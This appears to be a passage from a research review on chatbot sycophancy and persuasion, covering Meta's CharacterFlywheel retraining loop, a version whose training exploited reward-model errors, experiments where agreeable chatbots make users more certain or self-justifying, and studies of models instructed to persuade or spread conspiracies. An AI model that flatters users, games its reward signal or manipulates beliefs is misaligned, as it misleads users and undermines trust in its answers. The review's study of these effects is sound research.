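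*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer sequence. Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team selected conversations from users and internal testers, had annotators compare or rewrite answers, trained new reward models and used them to build the next version. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how regularly people used the characters and how much they interacted with them.

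Eight versions followed the public launch in July 2024. In week-long A/B tests, seven of them increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in regularity and 19.4% in depth. The exception was version 12. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high win rate, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards aimed to keep win rates below 65%. Optimizing too hard for a learned score can therefore reduce engagement, which gives a developer focused on engagement a reason to limit how much it optimizes in a single round.

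Nie and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, but their closest measures changed as one would expect if it had increased. Between the first version and the last, answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, answers that a language model judged cooperative rose from under 60% to over 80%, and preachy answers became less common. A chatbot that stopped refusing harmless requests and lecturing people would also show these changes, even if it agreed with no more false claims than before.

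Nie and colleagues did find that thumbs-up clicks could encourage flattery. Users often clicked at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict the clicks gave high scores to pleasantries. They compare this to the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o. They decided against using click predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning and relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences, but still used the predictions to help choose which sample answers the next version would imitate.

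Meta's records also show that one round's reward model can be poor at predicting the next round's ratings. Reward models trained on data up to September, October or November 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later batches 50–55% of the time for live conversations, where guessing would give 50%, and 56–62% of the time for stored ones. After the team added a new batch to the training data, accuracy on that kind of batch rose to 63–67% for live conversations and 72–74% for stored ones.

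Annotators' tastes may have changed between batches, although the team kept its guidelines consistent. The batches also contained different conversations with different versions of the model, and Nie and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to such differences in the data. Whatever the cause, the direction of training may vary more from round to round than a constant reward gap would imply. A preference for agreement could still persist across rounds, since these figures combine everything that influences a choice.

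A trait can also carry over without being rewarded. In one test, the team removed emojis from answers before the reward model scored them, so the chatbot couldn't earn a higher score by using more. Average emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the training prompts contained earlier conversations and the chatbot copied their style. Flattery in old conversations might pass to a new version in the same way, though the team did not test this.

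OpenAI's and Meta's processes fall between continuing from the last version and restarting. OpenAI describes post-training as starting from a base model, which imitates sample answers written by people or existing models before reinforcement learning begins. Meta's versions started from Llama 3.1 and imitated, among other things, high-scoring answers that recent models had given to users' prompts. Both processes resemble Roe and colleagues' restarts, in which traits rarely grew. But in those experiments, successors imitated their predecessor's answers, not just the ones raters would like best. If each version imitates the highest-scoring answers of the last, agreement could build up through the training data even when training restarts.

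### Are newer chatbots more sycophantic than older ones?

Independent tests do not find that newer chatbots are clearly more sycophantic than older ones, as they should be if agreement were growing with every round of retraining across the industry. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found that all of them agreed with users and flattered them on average. The first few were moderately less sycophantic than those that followed, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend were real, models would take another 10.1 years at that rate to become as sycophantic as a chatbot that the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic.

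Sycophancy rose and then fell across three generations of Google's Gemini. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The rise from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically significant but small, and 3.0 did not differ significantly from 2.0.

Sycophancy remains common, however. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Instructing them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but they then more often failed to show empathy when the user's situation called for it.

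According to Yao and colleagues' summary of an earlier benchmark, ELEPHANT, the 11 models tested protected the user's self-image more than human respondents did, by 45 percentage points on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models sided with whichever party the user was. Yao and colleagues also cite a comparison of 17 models in which training for desired behaviour increased sycophancy, while larger size and training for reasoning made models more resistant to it. These opposing effects could leave the overall level of sycophancy roughly unchanged from one generation to the next.

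Developers' countermeasures may also help explain the flat trend. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. Such measures may be offsetting a real pressure from ratings, or that pressure may never have been strong enough for its effects to accumulate. Comparing models by release date cannot show which explanation is right, because developers change their data, reward signals and base models at the same time. The measurements are evidence against steady, unchecked growth in sycophancy since 2024, but they provide no evidence that countermeasures have reduced it across the industry.

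### Do a model's answers also become less varied?

Repeated training can also narrow the range of positions that a chatbot presents. Suppose a model starts by giving two opposing answers equally often to a neutral question, and 70% of raters prefer the first (a reward gap of about 0.85). At optimisation strength 1, the trained model gives the first answer 70% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. At strength 5, or after five rounds at strength 1 that each continue from the last, it gives that answer about 99% of the time, and the answer preferred by 30% of raters appears only about 1% of the time.

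Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, examined what else a model loses during training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, each reflecting one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side at a time, then tested them on questions left out of the training, including all those about work and family.

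When the models learned by imitating the favoured answers, they soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions. Preference training also moved the models steadily towards that side. The shift appeared even when the models answered in their own words, although they had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when asked. At first, a model could easily answer from either perspective, but with more training it increasingly gave the favoured answer whichever perspective the researchers requested. This was usually because it could no longer identify which answer belonged to the opposing view, and only occasionally because it recognised the answer but didn't follow the instruction. After a little extra training on matching answers to perspectives, Llama 3.1 recovered from near zero to over 90% on both recognising and following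 the requested view, while still mostly giving the favoured answer by default.

This kind of narrowing makes it harder for a chatbot to mirror each user's opinions, which is one form of sycophancy. A chatbot can mirror users who disagree with each other only if it can argue for both sides, and a model that has lost this ability will tend to give everyone the same view. One-sided training would therefore be more likely to homogenise users' views than to polarise them, if it affected them at all. However, Dierking and colleagues deliberately used a one-sided signal, which they say does not represent the mixture of goals in the training of deployed models. Ratings that reward agreement with both supporters and opponents would train a model to argue both positions.

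Dierking and colleagues propose a correction in which the developer specifies how often each perspective should appear and penalises the model for departing from that target. If ordinary training would give perspective $s$ a share $p(s)$ and the target share is $q(s)$, the best compromise is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \eta},$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. In the example above, ordinary training at strength 5 gave the majority's answer a share of about 99%. With a target of 50% for each side, the share falls to about 89% if $\eta$ is 5 and to 67% if $\eta$ is 1. The correction changes only how often each perspective appears, so within a perspective the model still favours the answers that score best. In a preliminary test on a version of Llama 3 8B, the researchers rewarded one side of one cultural difference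 and set a target for another. In both settings they tried, the model moved towards the rewarded side on the first while its mix of views on the second came closer to the target.

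## Does a conversation with an agreeable chatbot change what people believe?

A short conversation with a chatbot instructed to agree can make people slightly surer of a political opinion. It also leaves people much surer that they were right in a quarrel than a conversation with a disapproving chatbot does. Ordinary chatbots have had no detectable effect on how extreme people's political opinions are, and in an experiment on 30 kinds of decision, their advice moved people away from their first inclination. Much of the difference between these results comes from what each team compared the agreeable chatbot with.

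### Political opinions

The main experiments on politics appear in the preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and cover 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, the researchers divided 1,083 Americans into four groups for a short chat with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control: one with the ordinary chatbot, one with a version instructed to affirm their perspective, and one with a version instructed to question their beliefs. The control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the chat, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

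Iyer reports that, compared with the control group, people who talked with the sycophantic chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while those who talked with the disagreeable chatbot became 2.28 points less extreme. These are small changes on a 100-point scale. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

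A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Rathje and colleagues conclude from all three experiments that sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and that disagreeable ones made them less so. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann interpret the same results more cautiously. They say that standard models had no effect and that models explicitly told to agree or disagree only sometimes shifted attitudes.

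Participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This could make agreement more persuasive, because a person who thinks the chatbot is impartial may treat its agreement as independent confirmation. After talking with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more inclined to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

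### Is it the flattery or the facts?

A sycophantic chatbot can praise a user's view, supply facts that support it, or do both. Rathje and colleagues separated the praise from the facts in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated the user's view or disagreed with it.

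When the chatbots gave facts, people ended up more extreme after talking with the sycophantic version than after talking with the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no such difference when the chatbots gave no facts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from supporting facts making people more extreme and how much from opposing facts making them less so. Enjoyment, by contrast, depended mainly on validation.

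If users rate a chatbot by how much they enjoy talking with it, their ratings will mainly reward validation, which on its own had little effect on political attitudes. A chatbot that learned only to praise people could therefore earn better ratings in every retraining round without making anyone's opinions more extreme. But praise and one-sided facts may be hard to separate in practice. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot flattered its users and was also 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the view the user already leaned towards.

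Even accurate information can have this effect. A person who hears three sound arguments for gun control and none against has some reason to become more confident, but they make a mistake if they don't allow for the arguments the chatbot left out.

### What happens in personal quarrels?

People also ask chatbots about their own disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

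On general requests for advice, the human answers from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The researchers report the models' rate as 48% higher. They probably mean percentage points, since they label their results as differences from the human rate, and that would put the models at about 87%. However, the rate counts only answers that explicitly approve or disapprove, and the median model gave such an answer to just 885 of the 3,027 questions. In a 2025 preprint of the same work, Cheng and colleagues say the finding also holds when they count implicit approval.

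The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had blamed. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions that users described, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, again counting only explicit verdicts.

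The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read one reply, which either endorsed their behaviour or sided with the community against them. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows the average after sycophantic answers minus the average after non-sycophantic ones, with the relative change in brackets.

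| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 804 | +2.04 (+62%) | −1.45 (−28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed source | 801 | +1.53 (+43%) | −1.03 (−21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (+25%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people who remember an argument can rely on more than a chatbot's opinion of it. Even these effects may not extend to a long-running feud, because Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly so that participants' beliefs would have room to change.

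In an exploratory analysis, participants who had received a sycophantic reply were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in messages to the other person in the dispute. 50% did so, compared with 75% of those who had received a non-sycophantic reply.

Neither a warm, humanlike tone nor telling participants that a person had written the reply made a significant difference to either judgement, although participants trusted the reply more and rated it higher when they believed a person had written it. Labelling advice as AI-generated may therefore make people like it less without making them less susceptible to it. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by sycophancy, which makes the impression of impartiality in the political experiments more worrying.

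Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, by about 6% to 9% in two of the experiments, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it. When Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic, people instead found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The two results are compatible if people already get about as much endorsement as they want, which Naveed and Fain's ratings also suggested.

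### How much depends on the comparison?

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed people's behaviour with one that disapproved of it. Judging by their percentages, people in the live chats rated themselves at about 5.2 for being in the right after talking with the endorsing chatbot, and about 4.2 after talking with the disapproving one. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from endorsement raising people's ratings and how much from disapproval lowering them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often read "neutral" answers as implicit approval.

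The dogs-and-cats group provides such a baseline for the political experiments. Without it, Rathje and colleagues could have reported only the difference between the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots, about 5 points (2.68 + 2.28). Nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable chatbot making people less extreme.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared the choices people made with and without talking to a chatbot first. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning. When deciding how much money to send to another person, for example, they could lean towards "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then talked with an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic version, or neither, before making their final choice. The researchers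 measured polarisation as the difference between the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

The ordinary chatbot reduced this difference by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. The reduction was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, while polarisation increased significantly in only one. However, 82.3% of the 249 researchers who predicted the results thought the chatbot would increase polarisation.

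People can still learn something they had overlooked from a chatbot that favors their view. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, so about 38% of the arguments that took a side opposed that leaning. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used it were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the useful information in the advice generally outweighed the effect of the sycophancy.

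The more sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user, and it reduced polarisation significantly less than the ordinary version. But it did not significantly increase polarisation compared with no chat.

Using a chatbot did not entrench people's leanings in this experiment, but a more agreeable chatbot left them closer to those leanings than a less agreeable one did. The second comparison fits the loop's third link better, because that link concerns the change from one version to the next. However, if ordinary advice elsewhere also draws people away from their first leanings, a rise in sycophancy would have to outweigh this benefit before using a chatbot left people more entrenched than not using one.

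It may also be easier to change someone's mind about an investment they have just been asked to make than about abortion. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks or between objective and subjective ones, but in most tasks participants had formed their leaning only moments earlier.

### Is the agreement realistic?

In these experiments, researchers instructed chatbots to be sycophantic, which can make them much more sycophantic than training does. Conlon and Schwardmann checked this by sending the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, but their more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than existing models.

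In their live chats, by contrast, Cheng and colleagues used a sycophantic chatbot that endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the disapproving chatbot was the unusual one. In the political experiments, the instructions clearly mattered, since the same GPT-4o had no significant effect on extremity without them.

People notice when instructions make one chatbot much more sycophantic than another. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's d, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 99% of those for the highly sycophantic chatbots lie above the average for the others.

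A round of retraining would usually change a chatbot much less than the instructions did. If it changed sycophancy by a tenth as much, and if the effect on beliefs is proportional to the change in sycophancy, which nobody has shown, extremity would rise by about 0.27 points. An experiment with a few hundred people per group would probably not detect an increase that small.

How much a chatbot agrees with people also depends on how they phrase their messages. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When users stated the same claim instead, sycophancy was 24 percentage points higher, and it rose further as they sounded more certain. An experiment in which people state and defend an opinion may therefore produce more agreement than they would get by asking about the topic. This also suggests how a chatbot could entrench someone's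 opinion without any retraining. As the person became surer and wrote more assertively, the chatbot would agree more.

### Could the participants or the scales distort the results?

Participants who notice that a chatbot keeps agreeing with them may guess what the experiment is about. Someone who rates gun control before and after chatting about it can easily suspect that the researchers are testing whether the chat changed their mind. They might exaggerate the change to be helpful, or repeat their first answer to look consistent. Researchers can measure the effect of simply answering twice with a control group that chats about pets, but people in that group have less reason to suspect that anyone is trying to influence them.

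*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) asked participants whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but disagreement was harder to recognise, particularly when the chatbot was presented as belonging to the participant's own political group. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone may have hidden the disagreement. The results held among participants who had clearly recognised the chatbot's position, but this check does not account for those who guessed why it disagreed with them.

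Participants guessing what the researchers wanted is a less likely explanation for Conlon and Schwardmann's results. Participants had incentives to choose well, so choosing to please the researchers could leave them worse off. If they shared the experts' expectations, they would also have expected the chatbot to make choices more polarised, but it made choices less polarised.

Experiments can also underestimate the effect of agreement, and make disagreement look more powerful than it is, on topics where many people start at the ends of the scale. Suppose three supporters of gun control score 60, 80 and 100, where 50 is neutral and 100 is the maximum. A sycophantic chatbot that pushes each of them up 10 points leaves them at 70, 90 and 100, because the third person cannot go any higher, so the average rises by only 6.7 points. A disagreeable chatbot that pushes equally hard in the other direction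 lowers the average by 10.

Measuring certainty as well as position helps, because a person who already scores 100 for support may still have room to become more certain. But the certainty scale also has a maximum, and people with extreme opinions are often close to it.

### Does a firmer view mean a narrower one?

The political experiments measured entrenchment, and people's belief that they were right in a quarrel is the same kind of outcome. But greater confidence alone does not show entrenchment. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident in their decisions, even as their choices moved away from their original leanings, so many may have become surer of a decision they had changed.

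These results don't show individual narrowing, because a supporter of gun control who moves from 75 to 78 may still find all the same policies acceptable. To detect narrowing, researchers would have to ask people which policies they would accept or which arguments they would take seriously.

Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their perspective. Such answers could narrow what users think about, but this finding is about the chatbot's answers, not users' thoughts.

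In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind a series of numbers and often test only examples that fit their first guess. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the results show that using AI may strengthen this habit. A person who tests only one idea is considering fewer possibilities, which resembles individual narrowing, but a guess about numbers is very different from a political or moral conviction.

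Entrenchment doesn't show homogenisation either. As in the example of the drinks tax, people on opposite sides who become more extreme move further apart.

When the ordinary chatbot reduced polarisation, people who had started with opposite leanings made more similar choices. This result looks the most reassuring about entrenchment, but it could also point towards homogenisation. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy also improved, so some of the convergence was probably learning. But when the right choice depends on a person's own values, such as how much money to give away, people may also converge because they have all heard the same considerations from the same chatbot.

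## How far can a chatbot move people away from their views?

A chatbot instructed to argue for a position can move people's opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale in 15 minutes. Much of that change fades within a month, but some of it can last for most of a year. The sycophantic chatbot in the gun control experiment shifted opinions by less than 3 points. Persuasion experiments provide the best measurements of how much a conversation can change a belief, but the researchers chose the direction of the change in advance. In ordinary use, nobody assigns the chatbot a position to argue for.

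### Conspiracy beliefs

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then spent about eight minutes chatting with GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and told to talk them out of the theory. The control group chatted with it about something else. The debunking chat lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Even among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by 5.8 points.

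Two months later, participants in the first experiment believed the theory no more strongly than they had right after the chat. If the 14% who didn't answer the follow-up had all gone back to their original ratings, the reduction would still have been 12.7 points.

These figures come from the original paper, which the researchers have since corrected. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect still lasted two months.

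Other experiments have had similar results. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, by a separate group (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that it works despite, not because of, people knowing they are talking to an AI.

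The chatbot's arguments may not be the only reason belief fell, though. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* tested a chatbot that presented no facts and only asked people about their reasons and doubts. Belief fell about as much among people who reflected on their reasons or doubts without a chatbot. It did not fall among the most conspiracy-minded participants. Reflecting on reasons cannot explain Costello and colleagues' result, because their control group also wrote down the evidence for their beliefs. Reflecting on doubts might explain part of it, since only the debunking chat encouraged people to do that.

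The same technique can also spread conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers instructed models to mislead people, and their belief in the theories rose. The instructions determined which way people's views moved. When a later conversation corrected the false claims, participants typically ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

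### Political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on political persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers gave the model a stance to argue for, and participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's stance, and those who had disagreed with it at the start moved 15.2. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5.

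Opinions of presidential candidates are harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had over 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election. The opposing candidate's voters moved towards the chatbot's candidate by almost 4 points in one case and about 2.3 in the other, according to *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* in Science News. Scientific American reports larger effects among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai, notes that the effects reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure.

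Chatbots that campaigned for a voter's own candidate had little effect, but many of these voters presumably started near the top of the scale and had little room to move up. The result is therefore limited evidence that one-sided support moves people less than one-sided opposition does, which would be reassuring about agreeable chatbots.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had participants exchange messages, typically for 14 minutes, with either a model or a person trying to change their view on one of ten British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who picked the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a control chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the models by about 13.9. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against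 the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they did not become significantly more persuasive.

The models also influenced how much people donated. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked with professional fundraisers.

The conditions in these experiments favour persuasion. Participants were paid volunteers who gave a political discussion their attention for several minutes, whereas people outside an experiment can close the window when a chatbot starts arguing. Nature Asia points out that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. This may have made them more resistant, or more willing to report a change.

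### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Chatbots persuade largely by supplying many factual claims. In the 2025 experiments, a model told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to moral values worked less well. Lin and colleagues also found that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success out of 27 strategies.

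In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by making a model write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the model became no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Because the messages were also shorter and slower, the test cannot isolate the effect of having fewer claims. But across conversations, persuasion was more closely associated with the number of claims than with the number of words.

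Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a conversation partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. Lying itself doesn't seem to help, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed a model to use fabricated information in the 2025 experiments, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

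Tailoring the conversation to the individual adds little to its persuasive effect. In the same experiments, giving models information about the participant, such as their initial opinion and the reasons for it, increased the effect by 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. If generic messages work nearly as well as tailored ones, a chatbot doesn't need a profile of each user to influence many of them in the same direction.

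### Can training make a chatbot more persuasive?

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on over 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, they used it to choose the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates, a method called best-of-N selection. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive and commercial models about 0.63 points more persuasive.

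Developers can therefore train a chatbot to change users' minds by rewarding it when it does. A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer, not whether it changed their mind.

Ratings could still make chatbots more persuasive indirectly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the model write like a debater, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by 11.8 points out of 100, and their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6.4. If users also give more thumbs up to answers full of information, training on those clicks would favour the feature that persuades people. The chatbot would then argue more effectively for whichever side it took. If it took the user's side, it could entrench their views, since facts seemed to matter more than validation in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. No experiment has yet tested whether training on ratings makes chatbots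 more persuasive in this way.

Ordinary updates can change how persuasive a model is. Given the same instructions to persuade, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people about 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's additional training, because they believe the two versions are the same size. They estimate that making a model ten times larger would add only about 1.6 points. OpenAI has not published enough about the additional training to show whether user ratings contributed.

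### How long do the changes last?

| Topic | Experiment | Time of follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | Costello and colleagues | 2 months | No significant decline |
| US presidential candidates | Lin and colleagues | 1 month | About a third |
| British political issues, GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36–42% |
| British policies, several models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5–10 months | 14% |

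The study in the last row has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, half of them at least ten months after their conversation. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new choice about four and a half months later.

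Political opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people kept 40% of the change each month, only $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.01%, of an initial 12.9-point shift would remain after ten months. Instead, 1.9 points remained. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models. People are also unlikely to still report a change months later just to please the researchers.

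Changes in beliefs about conspiracies may last longer because these beliefs concern facts. Someone who learns that their main evidence for a conspiracy theory was false may have no reason to start believing the theory again, while someone who changes their mind about a tax will keep hearing arguments for their old view.

To contribute to the loop, a change in belief has to last long enough to affect the ratings for a later retraining round. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year were roughly ten weeks apart. If the 2.68-point increase in extremity after a sycophantic chat about gun control faded like the changes in political opinion in the table, about 1 point would remain after a month and 0.4 after ten months, too little to alter many ratings. A single conversation would therefore contribute very little to the loop, unless later conversations renewed its effect.

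### What if the chatbot has a slant but no instruction to persuade?

A chatbot may influence people's views even when they only ask it for help with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant influenced both the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

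This experiment is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a debate is, because the assistant only helped with a task. It may have shifted people's views partly because they had just put the opinion into their own words. But the experiment used an early language model with an artificial slant and surveyed people immediately after they wrote, so it cannot show how strongly a current chatbot's own leanings affect people or how long the effect lasts.

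Chatbots have political leanings. According to the research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, Motoki and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured the Democrats in the United States, Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain. The direction and size of the slant vary with the model, the wording of the question and the test.

One slanted model with many users could make their opinions more alike, because its arguments move opponents more than supporters. Suppose half the users rate a policy at 30 and half at 70, a gap of 40 points. In the 2025 experiments, people moved 9.4 points on average, and opponents moved 15.2. If the two groups were equally large, supporters would have moved about 3.6. Shifts of that size would put opponents at 45.2 and supporters at 73.6, reducing the gap to 28.4 points. A chatbot that only leaned towards one side would probably have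 a much smaller effect than one instructed to persuade, and most of the effect might fade within weeks, but it could affect everyone who asked about the policy.

People are harder to influence if they notice a chatbot's slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting participants' misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. This may offer little protection against sycophancy, since people tend to see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased.

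### Do ordinary chatbots moderate political views?

The best evidence that chatbots move people away from their views is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot made people's choices less polarised. The persuasion trials help explain this result. People readily change their views when they hear facts against their position, so the opposing arguments in a sycophantic answer could outweigh the supporting ones even when there are fewer of them.

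Evidence on established political opinions is thinner. The ordinary chatbot in the gun control experiment neither clearly entrenched nor clearly moderated them.

A fall in polarisation also doesn't show that a chatbot is balanced. If a balanced chatbot moves the same two groups of users, at 30 and 70, a quarter of the way towards 50, they end up at 35 and 65. If a slanted one moves them a quarter of the way towards 70, they end up at 40 and 70. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 30 in both cases, but the slanted chatbot also raises the average opinion from 50 to 55. If researchers report only the gap, both chatbots will appear to moderate opinion, so they need to report the average as well.

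*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* argues that no long field experiment has adequately tested whether chatbots moderate or mirror users' political views in everyday use. It proposes following 600 to 900 adults for six months. Some would use a chatbot as they like, and others would use the same chatbot instructed to present several perspectives.

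## Do effects on users build up over weeks of use?

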